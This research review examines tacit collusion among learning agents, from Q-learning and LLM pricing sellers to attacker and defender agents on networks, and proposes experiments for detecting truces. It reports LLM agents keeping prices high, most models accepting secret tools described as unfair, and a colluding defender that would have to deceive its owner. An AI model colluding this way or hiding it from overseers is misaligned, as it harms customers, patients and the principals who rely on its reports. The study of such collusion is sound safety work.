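*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses language-model agents to attack and defend working infrastructure at the same time. According to the paper, earlier work in which both sides learned used simplified actions that don't carry over to real systems, and earlier language-model agents didn't face each other on real systems. The new setup makes a more realistic test of collusion possible, but two agents that share a network for one exercise have little chance to develop a truce. They would need to carry memories or training from one exercise to the next.

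In *RvB* (2026), an attacking red agent and a defending blue agent meet in repeated rounds. When red breaks into a web application, it writes a report explaining how to repeat the attack. Blue uses the report to find and patch the faulty code, then checks that the application still works, which gives users some protection. Both agents run on the same model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They are opponents only in role, since red gives its findings to blue and both are supposed to make the system safer. If they colluded, red might report only flaws that were easy to fix, but that would be coordination between agents on the same side.

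Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AdvEvo-MARL*, do train language-model attackers and defenders together, but the attacks are malicious prompts and not network intrusions.

### Stalemates and cycles

None of these studies reports that a trained attacker and defender both stopped acting. The nearest case is a proof in an appendix to Hammar and Stadler's paper. If the defender always knew whether an intrusion was under way, it could act as soon as one began, so the attacker would do best never to start. Neither side acts in this equilibrium, but nobody is harmed, so inactivity on both sides can be a sign of successful deterrence.

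Sengupta and Kambhampati found cycling in the rival learning algorithm. The attacker found a good reply to one defence, the defender switched to another, and the attacker switched too. The defender did worse than if it had moved at random. Xie and colleagues mention swings in the agents' policies as a source of unstable estimates, and they designed their algorithm to dampen those swings. Hammar, Li and colleagues note that when each side keeps switching to its best reply, play never stabilises.

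All three groups treated instability as a fault in the training method, which makes sense if the goal is a strong defender. Researchers could easily treat a truce the same way. When an early shutdown turned out to be the best defence in Galinkin's 2022 model, the researchers changed the rewards. Someone who saw two agents stop fighting would probably also change the rewards and never publish the original result. The lack of reported truces is therefore only weak evidence that they don't happen.

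### A direct test

A direct test could use a CAGE-style network and score the defender as the hospital does. The attacker would earn points for stolen records and lose points when the defender discovered its tools. The simulator would record every theft, including those the hospital would miss because the defender never discovered them, so researchers could calculate a separate score for users based on records stolen and hours of service lost. Neither agent would see this score.

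*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) reports alignment scores for CybORG defenders separately from their reward, and one of its baselines is a defender that only monitors the network and never acts. In a study of collusion, a similar baseline would show how much harm users suffer when nobody defends them.

The same two agents would then play each other for many rounds and remember the earlier ones. Each round would have a small chance of being the last, so neither agent could plan to cheat in a known final round. In a comparison group, agents with identical rewards would face a new opponent every round. The result would meet the payoff definition of collusion if the attacker and the defender both scored better against the same opponent than against new ones, while the users scored worse.

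The strangers would have to train separately, since copies of one model might learn restraint from their pooled results.

The payoffs alone wouldn't show that each side holds back because the other does. To check this, the researchers could freeze the agents after training, force one to stop holding back for a single round, and watch how the other responds. Economists already use this kind of test on pricing algorithms.

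A defender's retaliation for a broken truce is harder to interpret in a cyber conflict, because any competent defender searches harder after a burst of attacks, even if there was no truce. The attacker's response is more informative. When Hammar and Stadler's defender was more likely to act, their attacker became less likely to start an intrusion and more likely to abandon one, as an ordinary intruder would to avoid getting caught. An attacker that was punishing a broken truce would instead steal more when the searches intensified, even at greater risk to itself.

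To test whether the defender punishes cheating, the researchers could remove the intruder after the forced attack and give the defender clear evidence that it was gone. If the defender still searched heavily for several more rounds and then eased off, that would look more like punishment than clean-up. The researchers should also check that the cheater lost more from the punishment than it had gained by cheating.

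Three variations would help rule out other explanations. The first would use zero-sum rewards on the same network, where any remaining slowdown would point to poor training. The second would score the defender on all thefts, including those it never discovered, which should give it much less reason to tolerate a quiet intruder. The third would lower the chance that the agents meet again, which should weaken restraint if it depends on future rounds.

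The test would need many independent runs, because collusion might appear in only a few of them. Hammar and Stadler's training took about five hours per run on a single graphics chip, so 100 runs of a similar size would take about 500 hours. Agents with long memories would probably take longer to train, but the computing time doesn't look prohibitive.

Finding no collusion would be little evidence against it if the agents were weak. In Galinkin and colleagues' study, the highest win rate for any defender was 31%, and agents that struggle to play a single game well may be unable to learn a truce over many games. If simulated agents did collude, the next step would be to repeat the test with language-model agents on working infrastructure, where each round would take longer and cost more.

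## Pricing algorithms in simulation and in real markets

Two shops that sell similar goods face a choice much like the one facing the two agents in the hospital. Both earn more if both keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Many sellers now leave pricing to software, so economists have studied whether the software could learn on its own to keep prices high. They have run a forced-cheating test on simulated sellers, and they also have evidence from real markets. Such real-world evidence is missing for attacking and defending agents.

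### How Q-learning works

Many of the simulations use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each state $s$ and a column for each action $a$. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total the program will earn if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses as well as it can afterwards. The discount factor $\delta$ gives later earnings less weight in that total.

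In most rounds the program takes the action with the highest entry in its current row, and in the rest it experiments with a random action. It then sees its profit $\pi$ and the new state $s'$, and corrects the one entry it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right].$$

The bracket is what the action now appears to be worth, and the learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far the entry moves towards it.

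In an example with invented numbers, two sellers charge a high price and each earn 0.3 per round. With $\delta = 0.95$, continuing forever is worth $0.3/(1-0.95) = 6$. Undercutting earns 0.4 that round, but the rival then lowers its price, and the most the program can earn from the next round onwards is worth 5.8, so undercutting is worth $0.4 + 0.95 \times 5.8 = 5.91$. Suppose the program's table wrongly lists it at 6.2. With $\alpha = 0.15$, one undercut lowers the entry to about 6.16. After eight undercuts the entry is below 6, and from then on the program undercuts only when it experiments.

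The program learns on its own that undercutting would start a price war, because undercutting leads to states with low values. But those values are low only if the rival responds with low prices, and the rival is learning at the same time. No theorem guarantees that two such programs will converge.

### Two programs in a simulated market

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave two Q-learning programs one product each to sell. Each unit cost 1 to make, and customers bought one product, the other or neither, depending on the prices. Sellers who competed fully would charge about 1.47, the Nash equilibrium of a single round, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.93.

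Each program chooses from 15 prices, which run from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. It stores only the two prices from the previous round, which gives 225 possible states and 3,375 entries in the table. The programs can't send messages, and they start with no information about the market. They choose at random at first, and the chance of a random choice in round $t$ falls as $e^{-\beta t}$.

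A session ended when neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 rounds. In the middle of the range of settings, this took 850,000 rounds on average. The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is a seller's average profit after learning, $\pi^N$ its profit under full competition and $\pi^M$ its profit under monopoly. The gain lay between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It was 85% in the combination that they examined most closely, with 1,000 sessions. Since monopoly prices would raise each seller's profit by about half, a gain of 85% means that profits were a little over 40% above the competitive level.

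Calvano and colleagues tested whether the trained programs were deterring each other from cutting prices, which high prices alone don't show. They forced one program to cut its price for a single round, then let both continue as trained. The rival cut its price in the next round. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, still above the competitive price. Both then returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the total discounted profits of the program that made it, typically by 3–4%.

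After a small forced price cut, both programs went even lower in the next round before returning to the old price. A system that merely drifts back to its resting point after a disturbance wouldn't move further away first.

The programs also punished price cuts only briefly. The formula for lasting restraint assumed permanent punishment, but these programs never learned it. Each kept making random price cuts while learning, so a pair that punished every cut forever would have got stuck in a price war. In 92% of sessions, the programs returned to their usual prices from any starting point. Two agents on a hospital network could likewise need a truce that resumes after accidental violations, and the simulation shows that trial and error can produce one.

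Changes to the market affected the profit gain very unevenly:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's costs a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Large random swings in demand | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Each trained seller meets a new rival | about 20% at first |
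| Sellers value the next round at 35% of this one | 16% |

A gain of up to 12% can appear even under competition, because the nearest available price may be above the competitive one. The last two results are therefore close to what would occur without collusion.

### Slow learning and identical sellers

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to a firm. A seller with a discount factor of $\delta = 0.95$ values profit 100 rounds away at 0.6% of the same profit today, so profit in round 850,000 is worth almost nothing to it. If each round lasted five minutes, round 850,000 would come after eight years.

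They also object that the simulated rivals run the same program, with the same settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment. Another pricing rule outperforms this program, so it isn't obvious why both firms would keep using it. Firms that synchronised their software this closely would seem to need an explicit cartel agreement, and then the software would only be carrying out a human plan.

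Calvano and colleagues accept that the timescale is an open problem, but note that profits begin to rise long before learning ends and that firms could train their software in advance. To test how much advance training would help, they paired each trained program with a new rival and switched off random experiments. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Advance training therefore saves time, but what a program has learned about one rival helps little against another until it adapts.

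The objection is a good argument against treating Q-learning as a model of the software shops actually run, but it is weaker against pricing software in general, because language-model sellers can reach high prices within a few dozen rounds. Lee (2026) found in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that they sometimes do so when their rivals run on other companies' models.

The number of prices sellers can choose from also affects the outcome. Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* simulated sellers that take turns setting prices. They learned collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from, but increasingly fell into price cycles when they had more. Even then, prices stayed above the competitive level.

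### Strategy or a failure to learn

Prices can also stay high because a program never properly tried low ones. Suppose a program tries undercutting its rival once, and the rival randomly picks an even lower price in the same round. The first program earns almost nothing, so it records a low value for undercutting, and it may never correct this error if it rarely experiments. If the rival has made a similar error, both charge high prices even though neither would punish the other for cutting them.

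Lee reports that Abada and Lambin (2023) showed that too little exploration can produce outcomes that merely look collusive. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices depend on whether a program learns from counterfactual payoffs, meaning what it would have earned at the prices it didn't charge. A program that can calculate these payoffs can discover that undercutting is profitable without first undercutting by accident. In an older simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, programs restricted output, and so raised prices, even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Such programs can't sustain a threat, so this result also makes it harder to infer collusion from outcomes.

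Calvano and colleagues discussed that simulation and ran the same kind of check on their own programs. Without memory, the programs earned only slightly more than the coarse price list would explain. Profit gains tended to be largest where the programs explored a lot, the opposite of what one would expect if poor exploration were causing the gains. Settings that produced harsher punishment also tended to produce higher profits, with a correlation of 76%.

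In about half of the sessions examined closely, each program was playing its best reply to the other. In the rest, the programs were usually close to doing so, and the average loss from falling short was 0.2% across all sessions. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply directly to Asker and co-authors in *Algorithmic Collusion*. They trace the disagreement to how the programs explore, and maintain that programs that experiment at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

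Both sides seem to be right about their own simulations. The forced price cut is convincing evidence of collusion between the programs that Calvano and colleagues trained, but it doesn't establish collusion in other studies that reported only high prices.

In cyber conflict, failure to learn may be a likelier danger than collusion. A pricing program can experiment thousands of times at little expense, but a hospital can't let its defending agent disconnect wards at random. An agent that searched hard a few times, found nothing and lost points for the disruption could conclude that searching hard is never worthwhile. If the intruder had also learned from too few attempts that large thefts end badly, the result would look like a truce. Patients would suffer just as they would under a real truce, but more practice in a simulator could correct the agents' mistaken beliefs, whereas it might strengthen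 a real truce.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) shows that banning software that retaliates would not be enough to prevent collusion, because sellers can collude without threats. In the paper's model, one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which over time does at least as well as the best single price it could have charged throughout. The other seller then picks any pricing policy that earns it at least as much as random pricing would. Both sellers end up with a substantial share of the monopoly revenue, even if the second seller ignores its rival's prices.

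Suppose two sellers with no production costs compete for a buyer who will pay up to £1 and always buys from the cheaper seller. One seller tosses a coin every round and charges £1 on heads and 45p on tails. The other uses a learning algorithm, which can charge 44p and sell every round, or charge 99p and sell only on heads, for an average of 49.5p a round. It learns to charge 99p. The coin-tosser sells on tails and averages 22.5p a round. The buyer pays 72p on average, although full competition would push the price close to zero.

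The learner is doing the best it can against the coin-tosser, which never responds to anything. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that some strategies of this general kind form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither seller would gain by switching to another algorithm. They conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without threats.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that this isn't collusion. Collusion takes at least two parties, and only the seller with the fixed price distribution is behaving non-competitively here. The learner does what any good pricing algorithm should do when demand is steady. If that counted as collusion, the learner would have no innocent way to set prices. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that researchers disagree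 about what follows from the result, and that much depends on the definition of "reasonable".

The dispute is largely about who deserves blame, and Hartline's position makes sense for a court. The payoff definition from Foxabbott and colleagues doesn't depend on blame. Both sellers gain and the buyer loses, so the case meets at least the definition's weak form. Hartline agrees that the outcome is non-competitive, and adds that a regulator may struggle to tell a seller that manipulates the market from one that prices naively.

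The FlipIt defender that gains by moving rarely when attacks take few resources is a close parallel, since neither side punishes the other. Forcing one side to break the pattern would not trigger retaliation, so a test for punishment alone would miss this case.

### German petrol stations

Simulations can't show whether this happens in real markets. The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examines petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. There was no list of which stations used it, so the study infers this from structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes in how a station sets its prices, such as a jump in the number of price changes per day. Most of the breaks came around the time the software became widely available, which suggests that the method works, although it will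 have misclassified some stations.

Stations also choose whether to adopt pricing software, so a simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable. A station might buy the software because a local price war had just ended, in which case its margins would have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since a brand's national decision is less likely to depend on conditions around any one station.

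Adopting pricing algorithms raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated this increase at 28% for two-station markets. The published abstract gives no percentage, so 28% is best treated as a rough guide.

The monopoly stations are an important comparison because software that raised margins only by predicting demand better should have benefited stations without rivals too. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, conclude in an article for competition lawyers that adoption may have softened competition.

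The petrol study doesn't show how the high margins arose. Nobody tested how a station would respond if its neighbour were made to cut its price, so the margins could reflect learned punishment, poor exploration or something like the coin-tosser. The stations might also have bought their software from the same supplier, which could then coordinate their prices without the software learning anything. Still, the study makes it hard to dismiss the simulations as irrelevant to real markets, because the effect appears only where rivals' programs compete with each other.

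Two other field studies had similar results. According to Lee, Musolff (2022) found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion, and Brown and MacKay (2023) found that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others. Brown and MacKay's result, unlike the one for petrol stations, doesn't require every seller to adopt an algorithm.

### How the conditions compare with cyber conflict

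These markets have several features that help sellers to keep prices high, and cyber conflict has only some of them.

Calvano and colleagues assume that each pricing program knows its rival's last price exactly, which is realistic for an online marketplace where software can look it up. Lee cites later work by the same group that reported similar results when sellers monitor each other imperfectly, so some uncertainty needn't prevent collusion. But the group warns that a price cut becomes hard to interpret if the rival may have had private reasons for it, such as a change in its costs.

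Private reasons and hidden moves are normal on a hospital network. Suppose an intruder breaks a truce on 5% of nights, and the hospital's alarm performs like the one in Galinkin and colleagues' simulation, which detected 60% of attacks and gave false alarms 10% of the time. Only about a quarter of the alarms would then follow a real breach, so a defender that punished every alarm would usually punish an intruder that had kept the truce that night. The intruder has a better view, so a truce would have to survive even though the defender often could not tell whether it had been broken.

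Sellers in these markets are also few and know their rivals. In the simulation, random entry and exit reduced collusion more than most other market changes, even though a newcomer stayed for at least 1,000 rounds on average. Punishments became mild, and cheating was often profitable. In cyber conflict, long-staying state-backed intruders come closest to being the few, known opponents that collusion favors, while ordinary criminals do not fit that description.

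The new-rival experiment suggests that intruders wouldn't collude with defenders just because they all ran the same model. All the programs in the experiment had the same design and settings, but collusion still collapsed when they were paired with new rivals, because each had learned its habits with a different one. Two agents could start with a truce only if they had trained against copies of each other. That could happen within one organisation, for instance between the red and blue agents planned for Britain's Cyber Shield. It's much less likely between the agents of a hospital's supplier and a ransomware gang.

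Sellers interact constantly, whereas the hospital's two agents meet once a night. At that rate, 850,000 rounds would take about 2,300 years, and even a tenth of that would take more than 200, so slow trial and error on a live network can't produce the hospital truce. Agents that acted every second could finish in ten days, but a second is usually too short to see what the other side has done. A simulator removes the problem of time, since the pricing programs needed only a few seconds of computing per session, but the agents still have to adapt to whoever they meet outside it. The worry about collusion on a live network therefore depends on agents learning from far fewer encounters than Q-learning needs.

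In all of these markets, both sellers profit when prices rise. In cyber conflict, whether a shared gain exists depends on how the agents are scored. If it does, inequality between the sides may matter less than one would expect. When one simulated seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, the profit gain fell only from 85% to 71%. But even unequal sellers both set prices on the same scale, so "charge more" is an easy pattern for two learners to find. An intruder that steals fewer records and a defender that runs fewer searches have no common scale, and no simulation here shows that learners can match such different kinds of restraint.

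Finally, the people harmed by collusion can do little about it. Simulated customers can only buy less. Patients are in an even weaker position because they may never hear of the leak, whereas drivers can see the price at the pump. In this respect, cyber conflict is more favourable to collusion than the petrol market is.

The comparison with cyber conflict fails because collusion affects the principals differently. When two petrol stations stop competing, both owners make more money, and neither has any reason to interfere with its software. When a defending agent deliberately does too little to stop an intruder, its own principal usually loses. A principal such as a hospital can audit the agent, change its score or replace it, and has a strong motive to do so if it discovers the collusion. A colluding defender therefore has to deceive the organisation that owns it, which no pricing program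 in these studies had to do.

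## Experiments with language-model agents in markets and contests

Q-learning programs start with no information about the market and need hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach high prices. A large language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, and its owner can tell it what to aim for. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two language-model agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. The agents reached high prices within 300 rounds.

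### How the wording of instructions changed prices

Both sellers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. In every round, each agent received its goal, the cost of making a unit, a price ceiling and a record of the last 100 rounds. The record showed both sellers' prices but only the agent's own sales and profit. The agent also got back its own notes on plans and insights from the previous round, because the model keeps no memory between rounds. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and they weren't told how demand worked or that the rival was a computer program.

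Fish and colleagues tested two sets of instructions, each in 21 runs. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. The cautious version added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The aggressive version suggested risky experiments and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

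With the aggressive instructions, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, compared with 1.47 under full competition and 1.92 under monopoly. The sellers' average profit was about 55% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With the cautious instructions, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the maximum. When asked whether a lower price would sell more, fresh copies of both kinds of agent answered yes 20 times out of 20, so the cautious agents' higher prices were not due to missing information about demand.

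A similar change of wording affected bidders' earnings in a simulated auction. Bidders reminded that lower bids mean lower payments earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for those reminded that higher bids win more often.

In another test, the researchers added to the aggressive instructions that early profit was preferable to late profit. This should weaken collusion because it makes future punishment matter less, but the average price barely moved, and price wars came up 1.7 times as often in the agents' plans. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the cautious version with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Prices averaged 1.79, and the sellers got about 43% of the possible profit gain, which is much less than GPT-4 got with the same instructions but still well above the competitive level.

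### Price wars in the agents' plans

Fish and colleagues suspected that the agents kept prices high to avoid price wars. To test this, they reset runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with one sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent set its price again. Over 3,024 restarts, prices rose by an average of 0.039, or about 5% of a monopolist's markup. The effect was larger for agents with the aggressive instructions, presumably because agents with the other instructions were already considering price wars when they set prices. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by almost the same amount.

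This is good evidence that an agent's written plans affect its prices, but weaker evidence that concern about price wars explains most of the high prices. The effect is small compared with the gap of about 0.22 between the aggressive agents' average price and the competitive price, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars. The restarts also erased the agents' notes on what they had learned, which could have affected prices.

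The agents responded only mildly to each other's prices. When a rival's price had been 10 cents lower, a seller with the cautious instructions charged about 1 cent less in the next round, and one with the aggressive instructions about 0.2 cents less. Calvano and colleagues' programs punished forced price cuts much more heavily, but the comparison is inexact because nobody forced the language-model sellers to cut prices.

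Lee also found little punishment in markets with four sellers. After round 30, sellers running on Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude cut their prices after only about a fifth of new undercuts by a rival. These agents may avoid cutting prices because they expect retaliation, whether or not the rival would retaliate. That expectation could come from the models' training text, although Fish and colleagues leave its origin open.

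### Patience, information and the number of sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied sellers that differed from each other. They used an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and told each agent how much to value future profit. They ran each set-up ten times. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

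Two patient sellers, which valued the next round at 95% of the current one, settled at an average price of 1.80, or 22% above the competitive price. They took 195 rounds on average, including the 100 rounds of stable prices needed to end the run. Two impatient sellers, told to ignore the future, settled at the competitive price. A patient seller paired with an impatient one settled at 1.62, or 10% above the competitive price. Telling agents to prefer early profit made no difference in the GPT-4 experiment, so the instruction may have to be much stronger to work.

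In another test, one patient seller saw both sellers' past prices while the other saw only its own. Prices averaged 1.58, or 7% above the competitive price. In a typical run, the seller with less information charged a steady 1.60 and didn't respond when its rival tried higher prices. The rival eventually settled at 1.55 and took some of its customers. Keppo and colleagues had predicted weaker collusion, using a model with the same threshold as the formula for lasting restraint, $x \ge g/(g+qL)$, where $q$ is the chance that cheating is noticed. This is the closest of their tests to the hospital case, where the intruder is better informed.

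They also conclude that collusion breaks down as more sellers join, but their figures overstate the decline. They compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and that benchmark falls with each new seller. Lee gives 1.33 for four sellers in the same market. The table shows the appropriate benchmarks, with those for three and five sellers calculated from the same demand formula:

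| Patient sellers | Average price charged | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 |

Three sellers charged the full monopoly price, possibly partly because it is a round number. Five sellers never met the test for stable prices, and their lowest price in the last round averaged 1.51. Even that is about 15% above the competitive price, not the 3% that Keppo and colleagues report. Adding sellers weakened collusion in this experiment, but less than the paper claims.

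High prices aren't always a sign of profitable collusion either. When the researchers replaced the DeepSeek model with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 2.31, far above the monopoly price. When both sellers charge that much, they lose so many customers that each earns only about 7% more than under competition, compared with about 51% more at the monopoly price.

### Does mixing models break collusion?

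Keppo and colleagues present collusion as fragile when sellers differ, and argue that regulators could use a diversity of algorithms to prevent it. But Lee finds that mixing models doesn't by itself reduce collusion. In his experiment, four sellers ran on the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with a shortened version of the cautious instructions. He tested every possible market made up of one model, two models in equal numbers, or all four, running each 20 times for 200 rounds.

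The choice of model made a large difference. Markets in which all four sellers ran on Claude got 79% of the possible profit gain, all-Gemini markets got 72%, and all-DeepSeek markets got 24%. Markets with only OpenAI's GPT-5-nano got −15%, mostly because prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that sellers earned less than under competition. The next table compares each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets it combines.

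| Mixed market | Profit gain | Average of its single-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% |
| DeepSeek and GPT | −11% | 5% |
| All four | 2% | 40% |

Gemini tends to raise the figure because its opening price is high. It opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude opened at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly levelled off, at a higher level when Gemini was in the market. However, the two largest increases could be chance after allowing for the number of mixtures tested, which was seven. The clearest drop was in the market with all four models.

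The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Keppo and colleagues mostly varied what the sellers wanted and what they could see, while Lee gave every seller the same goal and information and varied only the model. When Keppo and colleagues did vary the model, by pairing their usual one with one less than half its size, the price hardly changed. The larger model set a stable price and the smaller one gradually came to follow it, although the pair took more than twice as long to settle. Lee also describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which two firms chose how much to produce. Pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs from the same provider.

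The papers also use different baselines. Keppo and colleagues compare the mixed pair, one patient seller and one impatient, with two patient sellers, the more collusive of the two matched pairs. Under Lee's method, the baseline would be the average price of the two matched pairs, which is 1.64. The mixed pair charged 1.62, so by that measure mixing itself had almost no effect.

The strongest evidence that collusion is fragile comes from Keppo and colleagues, who paired a language model with a Q-learning program. Either can collude with its own kind, but the mixed pairs never settled within 1,000 rounds. However, the Q-learning programs had learned their strategies by playing another Q-learner, and Calvano and colleagues found that such programs need tens of thousands of rounds to adapt to a new rival. The experiment therefore shows that these pairs don't collude quickly, but it doesn't rule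 out collusion over more rounds.

In cyber conflict, then, using different companies' models may do little to prevent a truce between the hospital's agent and the intruder's agent. Their opposing goals and unequal information look like bigger obstacles. A truce could also benefit one side more than the other. In Lee's mixed markets, the models that did most to keep prices up earned less than rivals that slightly undercut them.

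### Telling agents not to collude

An owner could also instruct its agent not to collude. Keppo and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini, without explaining how to avoid collusion, and report that the agents responded to the instruction. But according to Lee, the study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, while an outside enforcement mechanism did. The studies used different markets and partly different models, so the effect of such an instruction is hard to predict.

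Keppo and colleagues note that firms may have little reason to include it. A hospital would usually have good reason to, but its agent would have to recognise its own behaviour as collusion, and the agent's notes may be a poor guide to whether it is colluding. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek agents wrote of "tacit collusion" even in markets where prices had fallen to about the competitive level. In four Gemini markets, prices got stuck at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit, and the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

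### Cooperation in a contest over shares

A pricing market is an odd model of a fight over a computer network. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, study something closer, a game in which agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. If two agents bid $x_1$ and $x_2$, the first earns

$$\pi_1 = \frac{2x_1}{x_1+x_2} - x_1.$$

As in FlipIt, if both sides scale back in proportion, they keep their shares and pay less. In the Nash equilibrium, each side bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If each bids 0.1, each earns 0.9.

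Yao and colleagues used Gemini Pro for both agents. Agents told to consider only the current round reached the Nash equilibrium. Those told to maximise their total over a known number of rounds identified the game as repeated but changed their bids very slowly. When the agents weren't told the number of rounds, their play was unstable. Lee's sellers weren't told the length of their game either, yet they often settled, so the instability may depend on the model or the game.

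The agents learned to bid low together only after the researchers had more or less told them how. The researchers explained that both agents would gain if they lowered their bids by the same factor, and suggested using a low bid as a signal and a high bid to punish an opponent that took advantage. The experiment shows that language models can carry out a truce once someone has explained it, but it is weak evidence that they would find one unaided.

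Even with this help, cooperation depended on visibility. In games with more than two agents, they didn't reach the cooperative outcome if they could see only the total of all bids. Yao and colleagues summarise the agents' behaviour with a weight $\theta$ that each agent puts on the others' payoffs:

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \max(\epsilon, I)\cdot\frac{\tau}{T}\cdot e^{-\lambda E}.$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the agent can see each opponent's moves and 0 if it can't, $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ are constants, and $\tau/T$ is the fraction of the game remaining. $E$ measures how far an opponent has bid above the cooperative level. Cooperation therefore fades towards the end of the game and drops sharply after an opponent cheats. The researchers inferred this formula from the agents' written reasoning and moves, so it describes these games and may not hold in others.

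The agents also tended to assume that an opponent's payoffs resembled their own. That works for two similar bidders, but a defending agent that assumed the same of an intruder would misjudge what the intruder wanted and which terms it might accept.

Yao and colleagues treat the low bids as the best outcome for society, but they add up only the bidders' payoffs. The network operator's income falls from 1 to 0.2. If the operator counts as a party, the low bidding is collusion under the payoff definition.

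### Secret alliances in two games

In all of the experiments above, agents could coordinate only through their moves. Zeng and Rudzicz instead offered agents a secret advantage and recorded whether they took it. They used two games. The first is Liar's Bar, the bluffing game with face-down cards, in which a failed challenge brings the challenger closer to elimination. The second is Cleanup, in which four agents collect apples beside a river. Pollution in the river stops the apples growing, so an agent has to spend time cleaning it. Agents can also "zap" a neighbour, freezing it for five steps.

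The researchers offered agents either a private channel to one other player or a stream of secret hints for two players. They told the agents that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Refusing carried no penalty.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time. However, both often accepted when the researchers kept the tool private and exclusive but no longer called it unfair. Claude then accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Under the same neutral wording, the two models accepted harmless tools at most 37% of the time, so they were not simply accepting whatever they were offered.

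Changing the wording could also reduce acceptance. When the offer raised ethical concerns, the larger models accepted at most 16% of the time, though three of the four smallest accepted more than half the time. Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the channel. The eight models with openly available weights accepted as often as before.

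Accepting a tool didn't always produce an alliance. GPT-4.1 usually chose Claude as its partner for the hints, and Claude refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to active hints. One model that refuses can therefore prevent many alliances, though it might accept a differently worded invitation.

Zeng and Rudzicz tested the effects of alliances by having four small models play Liar's Bar and Cleanup. In Liar's Bar, players with the private channel cut their rate of challenges from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. About three-quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, the scores of players outside the alliance largely stopped rising.

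The researchers also measured how equally the players shared the rewards, where 1 means all four earned the same and 0.5 means two players split everything equally. The private channel lowered this figure from 0.741 to 0.595 in Liar's Bar and from 0.937 to 0.670 in Cleanup. The hints had a smaller effect.

These results show that agents will use a means of collusion given to them, but not that they would invent one. The hints for Liar's Bar included an instruction that partners not challenge each other, so part of the effect was obedience. The models that played the games had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study shows what the larger models agreed to, but not how they would have played.

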